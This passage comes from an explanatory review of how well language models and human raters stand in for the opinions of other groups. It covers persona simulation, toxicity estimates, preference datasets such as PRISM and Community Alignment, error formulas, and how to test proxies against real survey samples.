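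The improvement was only partial, as the error remained larger than the difference between two samples of real people. Telling GPT-6.1-Sol not to follow the party line gave a smaller error once each party's percentages matched the real survey. The personas also overreacted to news stories. Real respondents shifted by about 0.10 standard deviations, while Qwen's ordinary personas shifted by 0.64 and those with lasting traits by 0.39 to 0.48.

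The traits are random, so they make a simulated crowd more realistic without revealing what any particular person thinks. Like fine-tuning, the method needs real survey results to begin with.

### Plausible answers with distorted relations

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked for similar distortions outside politics. They used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models fill in the questionnaire.

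The models usually got the direction of relationships right. For example, real employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Every model except one reproduced this chain, but the median model made it more than twice as strong (0.42 versus 0.16). The models also used less of the answer scale, and their average answers were about half a point lower than people's.

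Some relationships appeared only in the simulation. Seven other chains were not statistically significant among the employees, but four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers. Pooling many answers can make small effects significant, but even for the median single model, two of the seven chains were significant. When the researchers used simulated answers to build formulas for predicting real employees' performance, the formulas from 20 of the 37 models did worse than guessing the average for everyone.

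A statistical method with no language model scored 0.82 for overall similarity to the real data, about the same as the best of the 37 language models, which scored 0.81. It copied the range of answers and the correlations between them from the other 163 employees. The 100 employees' own answers scored 0.89.

The models did not exaggerate group differences on average. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager shifted its answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing its education shifted them by less than the real difference, and changing its gender had almost no effect. Exaggeration may therefore be worst where a label such as "Republican" suggests a whole set of opinions.

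### How far this resembles human stereotyping

People also tend to get the direction of group differences right but exaggerate their size, as Americans did when they imitated a typical liberal or conservative. People describe smaller gaps between parties when asked to draw the full range of opinion. Similarly, post-trained models usually estimate a group's answers better when asked for percentages than when asked to play its members.

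The base models tested by Grief-Albert and colleagues made group differences too small. If models simply absorbed stereotypes from human writing, base models should exaggerate these differences too. What people write about one another can explain some of the stereotypes' content, but post-training seems to make the differences larger.

A person's errors also depend on which group they belong to. Americans misjudge the opposing party's makeup more than their own party's, and raters project their own tastes onto others. A language model has no party or nationality, so a developer can't reduce its errors by choosing a model from the target group, as they could with a human rater.

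A simulation's errors can also be harder to notice than those of a rater who stereotypes Brazilians, because the simulation produces thousands of complete questionnaires that look like survey data. Researchers often check a questionnaire by measuring how consistently people answer related questions. In 79% of the comparisons by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the simulated employees scored higher on this check than the real ones, because their answers were too uniform.

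## When does a model estimate a group's view better than people do?

Language models' answers are too uniform to imitate a varied population, but uniformity can help when a developer wants a single number, such as the share of a group that would object to a comment. Guesses at that number vary widely between raters, while a model gives nearly the same estimate every time. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of how many women would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. The model therefore did better than a single rater, but it only matched a very small poll.

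### The error of an average

Suppose k guessers estimate what share of a group would object, and a developer averages their guesses. Amin and colleagues give the mean squared error of that average as

b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The bias, b, is the error that would remain after averaging an unlimited number of unrelated guesses. The variance, V, measures how widely guesses scatter around their average. The correlation, γ (gamma), measures how closely the guessers' remaining errors match, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. For example, guessers recruited in the same week may all guess a little too high because they read the same news story. As k grows, averaging shrinks the last term but leaves γV unchanged. The formula for averaging guesses in the earlier sections applies only when γ is 0.

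Suppose 30% of Brazilians would find the faith-based reply intrusive, and an American company wants to estimate that figure. It could ask randomly chosen Brazilians and count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. Each answer would have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and because the answers are unbiased and uncorrelated, the average of k answers would have an expected squared error of 0.21/k. The company could also ask Americans to guess the percentage, or use a model. In this example, the Americans' guesses have a bias of 10 points, a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.25, while the model's estimates have a bias of 22 points, a variance of 0.002 and no correlation between runs.

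| Number averaged | Brazilians' own answers | Americans' guesses | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.048 |

A single model estimate has an error of 0.22² + 0.002 ≈ 0.050, slightly less than the 0.0525 for four Brazilians. The company could truthfully report that the model did as well as a panel of four. But if the model is biased upward, its estimate will be around 52%, and the company will wrongly conclude that most Brazilians object. Running the model 50 times hardly helps, because nearly all of its error is bias. Asking 50 Brazilians reduces the typical miss from 22 points to 6.5. A model with the same variance could match them only if its bias were below 5 points.

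As with human guesses, the model's advantage disappears when the group is nearly unanimous. If only 5% of Brazilians objected, the same model's estimate would be slightly less accurate than a single Brazilian's answer.

Developers often use even fewer judges than a panel of four. For most of the InstructGPT comparisons, only one contractor gave a verdict, and one person's verdict is a very poor estimate of how many others would agree with it. Random errors in such verdicts can partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that affects them all does not.

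### Estimating who would call a comment toxic

Amin and colleagues had models from several companies estimate what share of women, men and non-binary people would call each of Duan and colleagues' 120 comments toxic. The true percentages came from about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people per comment, and neither the models nor the human guessers saw these direct answers. The researchers then simulated collecting one to ten answers per comment, drawing answers at random 1,000 times for each number.

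With one guess per comment, each of the three GPT models in the main comparison was more accurate than a single person for every group. The models' guesses varied much less than people's and were less biased. Averaging more human guesses improved accuracy quickly at first but soon made little further difference, as the formula predicts when guessers share a bias or make correlated errors. People were less accurate when they guessed about another gender, while the error of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, stayed fairly stable across the groups.

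If the answers to a typical comment had a variance of 0.15 to 0.21, a model as good as four answers, the middle of the three-to-five range, would typically miss the true percentage by about 19 to 23 points. That may be accurate enough to sort comments roughly by toxicity, but not to tell whether 40% or 60% of women would object to one.

The result also depended on the model, and people were more accurate than some models. Larger models were usually more accurate, but some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other companies. Averaging estimates from different companies' models reduced the error a little, though the best single model often beat the average. Raising the temperature made little difference.

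Post-training accounts for much of the models' consistency. In Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the variance of a single estimate was about 0.033 in the base version and 0.001 in the post-trained one. Average bias rose from about 1 point to 10, but the post-trained version was still more accurate when each version made one estimate. Averaging many estimates from the base version could remove much of the variance, but the results could still be wrong for individual comments, because estimates that are too high for some comments and too low for others can cancel out in the average bias.

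### Why people's biases may add up

Amin and colleagues suggest that people guess badly partly because they make two mistakes in the same direction. For example, an older rater might have to predict how people in their early twenties would judge a comment containing "slay", which they use as praise. He may think mainly of the few young people he knows, who happen to be easily offended, and he may also read the word as violent. If each mistake raises his estimate by 10 points, his total bias is 20 points, or 0.2. The square of that bias is 0.04, twice the sum of the two mistakes' squares. Two mistakes of equal size in opposite directions would cancel out.

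The researchers argue that a person's social circle and identity affect both kinds of mistake. A model's picture of a group comes mainly from pretraining, while post-training and the prompt affect how it turns that picture into a number. Its two kinds of mistake may therefore be less likely to reinforce each other.

The experiment measured only the total bias, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is correct. One of the researchers' examples is a man who underestimates how many women object to harassment because he knows too few of the women who object most and is less easily offended himself. But guessing about the other gender increased men's error less than women's. The evidence better supports the simpler conclusion that outsiders guess less accurately.

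### Narrower and rarer groups

A company may want the opinion of a much smaller group than women or men. To test how well models predict the views of smaller groups, Amin and colleagues used the DICES conversations, each of which more than 100 people had judged for safety. All 16 models tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with white raters. DICES contains no human guesses about other groups, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

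The researchers think models have too little reliable training text about such groups. Some of the increase could also arise because the "true" percentage for a small group is calculated from few people. If 30% of a group would object, a percentage based on 55 members has an expected squared error of 0.21/55 ≈ 0.004, and one based on 15 members has an expected squared error of 0.014. Even a perfect model would therefore appear to do worse on the smaller sample. This may also partly explain why models' errors on the toxicity comments were slightly larger for non-binary people.

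Several models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Gen Z (the youngest adults in the data) to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education, so small samples can't fully explain differences in accuracy. Models may have seen a lot of text about these young men, or the men's judgments may be easier to predict. A group's size is only a rough guide to how well a model can estimate its views.

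### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but doing so made some estimates of non-binary people's judgments much worse. One comment called all men trash, and 89% of the non-binary raters found it toxic. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasoned that the insult was aimed at men, not non-binary people, and estimated that 42% would find it toxic.

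The model should estimate how many people would object to a comment, but while reasoning it starts judging whether the comment fits the definition of toxicity. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift. People who react to a hostile tone may not care whom the comment grammatically targets.

In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, this drift lowered the estimates, so its effect on accuracy depended on what a model estimated without reasoning. Non-binary people found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-8B estimated 79%, so lower estimates made it more accurate. Qwen3-32B started at 61% and GPT-5.4 nano at 59%, so reasoning made both less accurate.

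Reasoning can also help, as it did in Verasight's simulated poll, where it reduced the average error. In that poll, the model predicted how each described person would answer, and the researchers added up the answers. Reasoning may help a model infer one person's opinion from their party and finances but make its estimates worse when it has to give a percentage directly. A developer can check by comparing the model's estimates, with and without reasoning, to some answers collected directly from the group.

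Longer instructions had mixed effects too. Adding definitions of toxicity and its levels generally made the GPT-OSS models more accurate, but adding three example comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate, perhaps because its estimates stayed too close to the examples.

### Where people keep an advantage

Predicting which comments divide the groups is the harder test for both models and human raters. Amin and colleagues gave 19 models the test of group differences described in the section on vicarious annotation. The table shows how closely the models' estimated differences correlated with the real ones.

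| Source of the estimates | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People guessing about their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.34 | Similar to people |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

For women and men, the best models had slightly higher correlations than people guessing about their own group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, most models did worse than people, and only GPT-5.1 with low or medium reasoning came close. Qwen's correlation fell from 0.31 for the first pair of groups to 0.07 for the second, so success with one pair did not carry over to the other.

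The evidence for a human advantage is moderate. The differences reported as significant have p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, and with 19 models, one or two such results could arise by chance. The people who showed this advantage also belonged to the groups in question. An American rater lacks that inside knowledge of Brazilians, so the result gives a company little reason to prefer her guess to a model's when deciding whether Brazilians need a different reply.

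### Recognizing what a writer felt

Models can also do better than people when they predict one person's answer instead of a group's average. In Li and colleagues' study of emotions in social media posts, five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task as the human readers.

| | Reported emotions identified | Named emotions that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
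| Readers with the author's age group, gender and race | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Other readers | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

These are averages over the emotion categories. The models found many more of the emotions that authors reported than similar readers did, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be correct. For grief, sadness and curiosity, these readers did at least as well as the models. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

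The models' lead may come partly from their agreement with one another. For some comparisons, the researchers combined the answers about each post by majority vote. With 27 emotions to choose from, one reader may pick joy and another excitement, and neither gets a majority. On at least half the posts, the vote of readers who were dissimilar to the author matched none of the author's emotions. Scored individually, however, these readers averaged an F1 of 0.28, close to the 0.30 of readers who resembled the author.

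Models and people both missed many of the feelings that authors reported. One author introduced a pet dove in a cheerful sentence and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism, which the words alone hardly reveal. All five models are now old, and newer ones may read such posts better, but neither people nor models can identify a feeling from text that gives no sign of it.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

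*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also compared models with people at predicting how participants in an experiment would react. The experiment was about anger at work, and its 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, rated a man or a woman who had responded to an incident either angrily or without anger. The people and models had to predict 24 effects, which were the changes anger would cause in six ratings, such as warmth and competence, for each combination of the rated person's gender and the participant's.

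The models tested are now outdated, but the results show how averaging affects people and models differently. The errors below are mean squared errors, with effects measured in standard deviations.

| | Average error of one forecast | Error of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 runs | 0.22 | 0.10 |

On average, a single GPT-4 forecast had half the error of a single researcher's, mainly because a few researchers were very wrong. The median error was 0.09 for both. Averaging forecasts removed about 90% of the researchers' error but less of GPT-4's, so the researchers' combined forecast was slightly more accurate. GPT-4 would therefore have been a reasonable substitute for one randomly chosen expert but had no advantage over the whole panel.

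The averaged forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the researchers. Lippert and colleagues note that these correlations came largely from differences between the six ratings. It is easy to guess that anger makes someone seem less warm and more out of control. The study was about gender, and the researchers expected angry women to suffer a backlash that did not reliably appear.

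Models also beat experts in another early test, reported in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). The models were right 81.4% of the time and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. Predicting neuroscience results may depend more on knowing the research literature than on understanding what people want.

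People who forecast social science results have some of the same weaknesses as other proxies. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast for an effect was a good guide to its actual size. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

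Current models forecast study results better than simple statistical benchmarks do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Part of the model's error comes from noise in the studies themselves. On questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the error was about 0.015.

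The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time. The human forecasters' confidence, by contrast, was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Vivalt did not have people forecast the same effects, so the study cannot show that models beat people. Other evidence makes it likely that models would beat most individuals. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. He lists as an open question whether they can forecast what would happen if some condition were met, which is closer to predicting a treatment's effect.

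Models are often better at predicting whether an effect is positive or negative than at predicting its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the members of groups that discussed foreign policy decisions. The simulated effects matched the direction of the human ones in five of six comparisons but could differ in size. Coin tosses would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

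Some older results suggest where forecasts are least reliable. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, but their method had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A company would need to predict an interaction to know whether a line about faith would comfort Brazilians more than Americans.

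## What happens when AI is trained on one group's judgments for another?

Most raters give their own opinions rather than predict what another group wants, and the developer uses these opinions to train a model that serves everybody. The damage depends on how far the groups' opinions differ and how much of the difference carries over into the model. Average differences have mostly been small, but they can be large for texts about the groups themselves.

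### How far raters differ when they answer for themselves

Much of the early evidence comes from work on toxicity classifiers, the programs websites use to flag abusive comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, another was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment on a four-point scale.

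The African American and LGBTQ pools' average ratings each differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. These differences went in both directions and largely canceled out. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. A company that compared only the overall averages might have concluded that its choice of raters made little difference.

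But the two groups sometimes disagreed sharply about individual comments. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behavior, and all five LGBTQ raters found it toxic while none of the control raters did. About 71% of the comments with large differences between the groups' ratings mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no difference.

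Some of the large differences are probably due to chance. If ratings within a pool had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average ratings from two sets of five raters in that pool would differ by a point or more on about 5% of comments. Comments about identity may also divide people within each pool.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's ratings and measured how often it scored a toxic comment above a harmless one. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors (79%, compared with 75% for the control pool's and 71% for the African American pool's). It did worst on ordinary news comments (87%, compared with 90% and 91% for the others). Other people had labeled the test comments, so the scores partly reflect how closely each pool's ratings matched those people's labels.

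*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger survey that compared many more traits. In it, 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ people had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. The figure was 1.84 for people who considered religion very important (compared with those who did not consider it important), 1.33 for parents and 1.13 for members of racial or ethnic minorities. Men and women did not differ significantly. People who had been targets of toxic content were more likely to call a comment toxic, while those who had only seen others targeted were less likely to.

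Raters' beliefs can matter more than their demographic labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Black raters found these posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). A second study with 571 posts found weaker links with beliefs, in the same direction. A developer could therefore recruit a racially balanced pool of raters and still get ratings that mostly reflect one set of beliefs.

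### Training on the targeted group's own labels

*ModelCitizens* tests whether labels from the people a post is about produce a better toxicity classifier. Its 6,822 posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. The posts come from a collection of machine-generated statements, and GPT-4o wrote a surrounding conversation for many of them. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, judged whether each post would be toxic to that group, so the outsiders were at least partly guessing how other people would react.

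Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders overstated the harm more often than they understated it in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people, and did the reverse in posts about Asian people. The two kinds of error were more balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. The researchers suggest that Americans may be especially alert to insults against some groups and so see harm where members of those groups do not. Raters agreed only moderately, so two panels of three insiders would also have disagreed on some posts.

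The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts, counting the insiders' verdict as correct.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of insiders and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

Outsiders' labels accounted for 8 of the 10.9 points of improvement, nearly three-quarters. Insiders' labels added 2.9 points, about 19 of the 669 posts, and their lead over the combined labels was only two posts. Training on outsiders' judgments was therefore much better than no training, even by the insiders' own standard. The result also suggests that a developer could include outsiders without losing much, as long as insiders cast half the votes.

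Training on insiders' labels raised accuracy by 18 points for posts about LGBTQ+ people but by only 5 for posts about Jewish people. These figures are rough because there were only about 84 test posts per group on average.

### Who chooses the chatbot's replies

Preference data shape what a chatbot writes, whereas a toxicity classifier rates text written by others. An early Anthropic preference dataset contains judgments from only 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of the data. Two later projects aimed to recruit more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

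| | Anthropic's early dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants still tended to be white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. They wrote their own prompts, received up to four replies from a pool of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

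The models' rankings changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than among all participants. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But people in different regions may have asked about different things, and even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings, so these shifts are weak evidence about what Asians or Africans in general prefer.

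Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a sample of participants, picked the model that the sample rated highest, and checked how much other people liked it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of only American men usually made worse choices for the whole American sample than representative groups of the same size did.

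Samples of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative samples, but people who were not white were worse off. A company that checked only average satisfaction would have missed this loss.

People chose the most popular model in the American sample over three others at most 45% of the time, so most people still preferred a different one. Random choice would give 25%.

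### Differences between countries and within them

In their nationally representative survey, Zhang and colleagues showed people four replies to everyday prompts. One was a Llama model's default reply, and the researchers picked the other three to express contrasting or balanced values. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Translation may explain part of the Americans' stronger preference for the default, because the model wrote all four replies in English and most participants outside the US read professional translations.

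When the researchers set the default reply aside, the spread of preferences between secular and traditional replies looked much the same in every country. They suggest that everyday requests, such as a travel recommendation, may not bring out the national differences that appear in surveys about God or abortion.

If an American company releases a chatbot in Brazil, its American raters might be fairly good proxies for the average Brazilian on such prompts. But they could poorly represent the many Brazilians and Americans who would have preferred the less popular reply. Recruiting Brazilian raters would not help those users if the company still trained the model to give everyone the majority's choice.

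Recruitment also cannot help if the replies raters choose from are all similar. To show this, the researchers replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on its choices using several standard methods. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models hardly moved toward the chosen value. They expressed it better than the original model only about half the time.

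The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the fine-tuned models now beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The models could already write traditional replies but rarely did so unless asked for diverse values.

### Preference labels from a model playing a group

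Developers can also have a language model judge texts or replies as if it were a member of the missing group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales, with and without being given a profile such as "woman" or "Black". The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the answers of real raters from that group.

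Their similarity score is 1 − D/4, where D is the average number of scale steps that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In one example, two of four women rated a comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one rated it very offensive. A large Llama model asked to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". This left only 16% for the other ratings, although half the women chose one of them, so D is 1.3 and the score is 0.67.

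When given no profile, the models came closest to the answers of white and college-educated raters. Base models were on average 0.089 further from Black raters' answers than from white raters' answers, equivalent to moving 36% of the probability one step further from Black raters' answers. The average gap was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions.

Adding a demographic profile to the prompt did little on average to close such gaps in instruction-tuned models, because it brought their answers closer to those of majority groups but moved them further from those of minority groups. The move away from minority groups was largest for offensiveness ratings, and profiles that combined two traits made it larger. A developer who adds "Black woman" to the prompt to make up for missing raters may therefore get labels that represent Black women less well than labels produced without a profile.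 The base models did not show this asymmetry, so instruction tuning is a possible cause.

Giving an AI model more detailed profiles of the people it simulates may not make its predictions more accurate. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that a generic persona with no specified traits produced nearly the same design preferences as personas with demographics and personalities. Simulated preferences also differed more from real ones when the designs were complex.

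Invented preferences may be more useful for teaching a model to adapt. *FSPO* (2025) uses synthetic users to train a model that personalizes its replies for real users. To avoid stereotypes, the method picks each synthetic user's preferred reply at random from two opposing viewpoints, then revises the user's description to fit. Ten such choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, including many that match no stereotype. The model is meant to learn a real Brazilian's tastes from that person, so the invented users do not have to represent Brazilians correctly.

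### When a convenient pool is good enough

Other evidence suggests that demographic gaps are often too small to matter much. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models' labels with those of individual raters in four datasets. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another. The level of disagreement among people about a text predicted the models' agreement with a rater far better than the rater's gender, race or education did. The choice of model and prompt also mattered.

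The models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but in a third dataset they agreed more with other raters about toxicity. Occhipinti and colleagues used the same offensiveness and politeness ratings and found a gap in the same direction. Brown and colleagues, however, gave the models no profiles. They also combined everyone who was not white into one group, which could hide a larger gap for Black raters.

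People within a group also differ a great deal. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which an existing toxicity classifier flags a comment. Choosing a separate cutoff for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. A company may therefore help users more by letting them set their own filter than by finding a better demographic mix of raters.

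Whether a convenient pool of raters is good enough depends on how much its preferences differ from the target population's and on how many people from that population the company could ask instead. Suppose half of Brazilians would choose the faith-based reply, and a company uses 100 American raters as proxies.

| Americans who would choose the faith-based reply | Typical error with 100 Americans | Brazilians needed for the same accuracy |
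|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 points | About 50 |
| 70% | 21 points | About 6 |

With a gap of 5 points, the Americans are a reasonable substitute unless the company can reach more than about 50 Brazilians.

Gaps are likely to be smallest where people want the same thing. PRISM's participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread across the scale. A convenient pool of raters is therefore probably adequate for judging whether a reply is clear or answers the question. It is riskier for judging remarks about a particular group, or words of comfort that mention God.

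### Accuracy and participation

Even if a company could predict perfectly which reply every Brazilian would choose, it would still have decided alone which replies to compare and what to do with the answers. Kirk and colleagues argue that participation can be valuable as a matter of justice, and that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". When a company predicts a person's answer instead of asking her, she can't refuse to take part, object to the question or change her mind after talking to others.

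Participants can also give answers that nobody thought to predict. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues had about 200 people in each country evaluate chatbot replies. Participants who liked none of the replies could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their preferred replies to four more prompts. Their answers helped the researchers decide which values to study. A model that predicts choices among a fixed set of replies could not have suggested new ones.

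Paying some Brazilians to rate replies does not amount to consent from Brazilians as a whole. A few hundred raters have no mandate to speak for the rest, and most will never learn how the company used their answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participation remains limited even in projects like theirs, because the people who provide feedback don't usually share in the profits. Asking people what they prefer is still different from predicting it, but the difference is smaller when asking only means paying them to choose among four replies.

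Medical ethicists have had a similar argument about patient preference predictors, which infer a patient's wishes from those of similar people. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that these models rely on bare statistics about a group. Many people think it would be wrong to convict a defendant only because most people like him are guilty, and basing a treatment decision only on what similar patients want may fail to respect the patient in the same way. Other critics note that the model may use facts, such as age or sex, that the patient would not regard as reasons for her choice.

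In 2022 the bioethicists EJ Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied that these objections don't justify rejecting predictors. An unconscious patient can't exercise her autonomy whichever method her doctors use. Without a predictor, the decision still depends on someone's guess, usually that of a relative who may project their own wishes onto her. People can also say in advance whether they would accept a prediction, which gives them some control over the method even if they never considered the particular treatment.

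The same reply partly applies to chatbots. A user in São Paulo who writes about her loss will get an answer whether or not anyone has predicted what Brazilians want. If the company refuses to use predictions because they are not consent, the answer will reflect its American raters' preferences instead, and she has not consented to that either. An imperfect prediction could represent her better, but it could also represent her worse, as shown by the profiles that moved models further from minority groups.

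But the medical argument depends on the patient being unable to answer. It doesn't apply to a company that predicts Brazilians' preferences to save money on a survey, because most Brazilians can answer one.

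## How can a proxy be tested against, and corrected by, the people it stands for?

A company that can survey even a few hundred Brazilians can use their answers to check whether its proxy predicts them well enough for the decision at hand. It can also use them to measure the proxy's average error and subtract that from the proxy's predictions.

### Designing the test

The company should first write down the decision. Suppose it will make the faith-based reply the default in Brazil if more than half of its Brazilian users prefer it. The proxy then has to estimate the share who prefer it, and an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 50%. A proxy that is typically off by 10 points is good enough if it estimates 80%, but not if it estimates 55%. If the company wants to choose a reply for each user instead, it has to test how well the proxy predicts individuals.

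Next, the company needs answers from a random sample of these users. With 200 people and an even split, the typical sampling error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points. If only volunteers take part, the test measures only how well the proxy predicts volunteers' answers.

The questions must be new to the proxy. If it is a language model, its training data may include the results of published polls. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends using models with documented training data or questions that are newer than the model's training data. Alternatively, it says, the company could list every question it might ask and test the model on a random sample of them. Answers the model has memorized would make up about the same proportion of the sample as of the full list, so the measured accuracy would still apply to that list. Questions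 that the company used to choose a model or improve a prompt are no longer new, so it should keep some questions and people back for a final test.

The result means little until the proxy is compared with simple alternatives, because a proxy that is no more accurate than they are adds nothing. These alternatives include giving every group the overall average, reusing another country's answers or last year's, and relying on the small real sample alone.

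People's own consistency sets a rough upper limit on a proxy's accuracy. Suppose 80% of Brazilians repeat their own answer after two weeks, and always predicting the faith-based reply matches 60% of them. A proxy that matches 65% has covered a quarter of the distance from 60% to 80%. A proxy can beat this limit, though. If everyone gives their usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time, two answers from the same person match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, while a proxy that always predicted the usual answer would match 90%.

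Finally, the company should report errors for each subgroup and for the differences between subgroups, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall average.

### What simple baselines revealed in Korea

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) ran a test in which the baselines changed the conclusion. They had two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's Korean model EXAONE, answer as about 8,000 invented Koreans, each with demographic details and a short life story. They then compared the models' answers to eight yes-or-no questions about digital services, such as streaming video and generative AI, with results from a 2024 national household survey of 8,693 people. Each Gemini panel cost about $25.

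The simulated and real percentages for the eight questions correlated at 0.81 for Gemini and 0.91 for EXAONE, so the models roughly captured which services were popular. But their estimates were off by an average of 17 and 14 points, respectively. When Kim and Cho divided the population into 14 groups by age and sex, the average errors were 18.3 and 15.1 points. Giving every group the national average would have produced an error of 11.6 points, so the simulated group estimates were less accurate than assuming the groups didn't differ at all. Gemini, for example, underestimated streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points.

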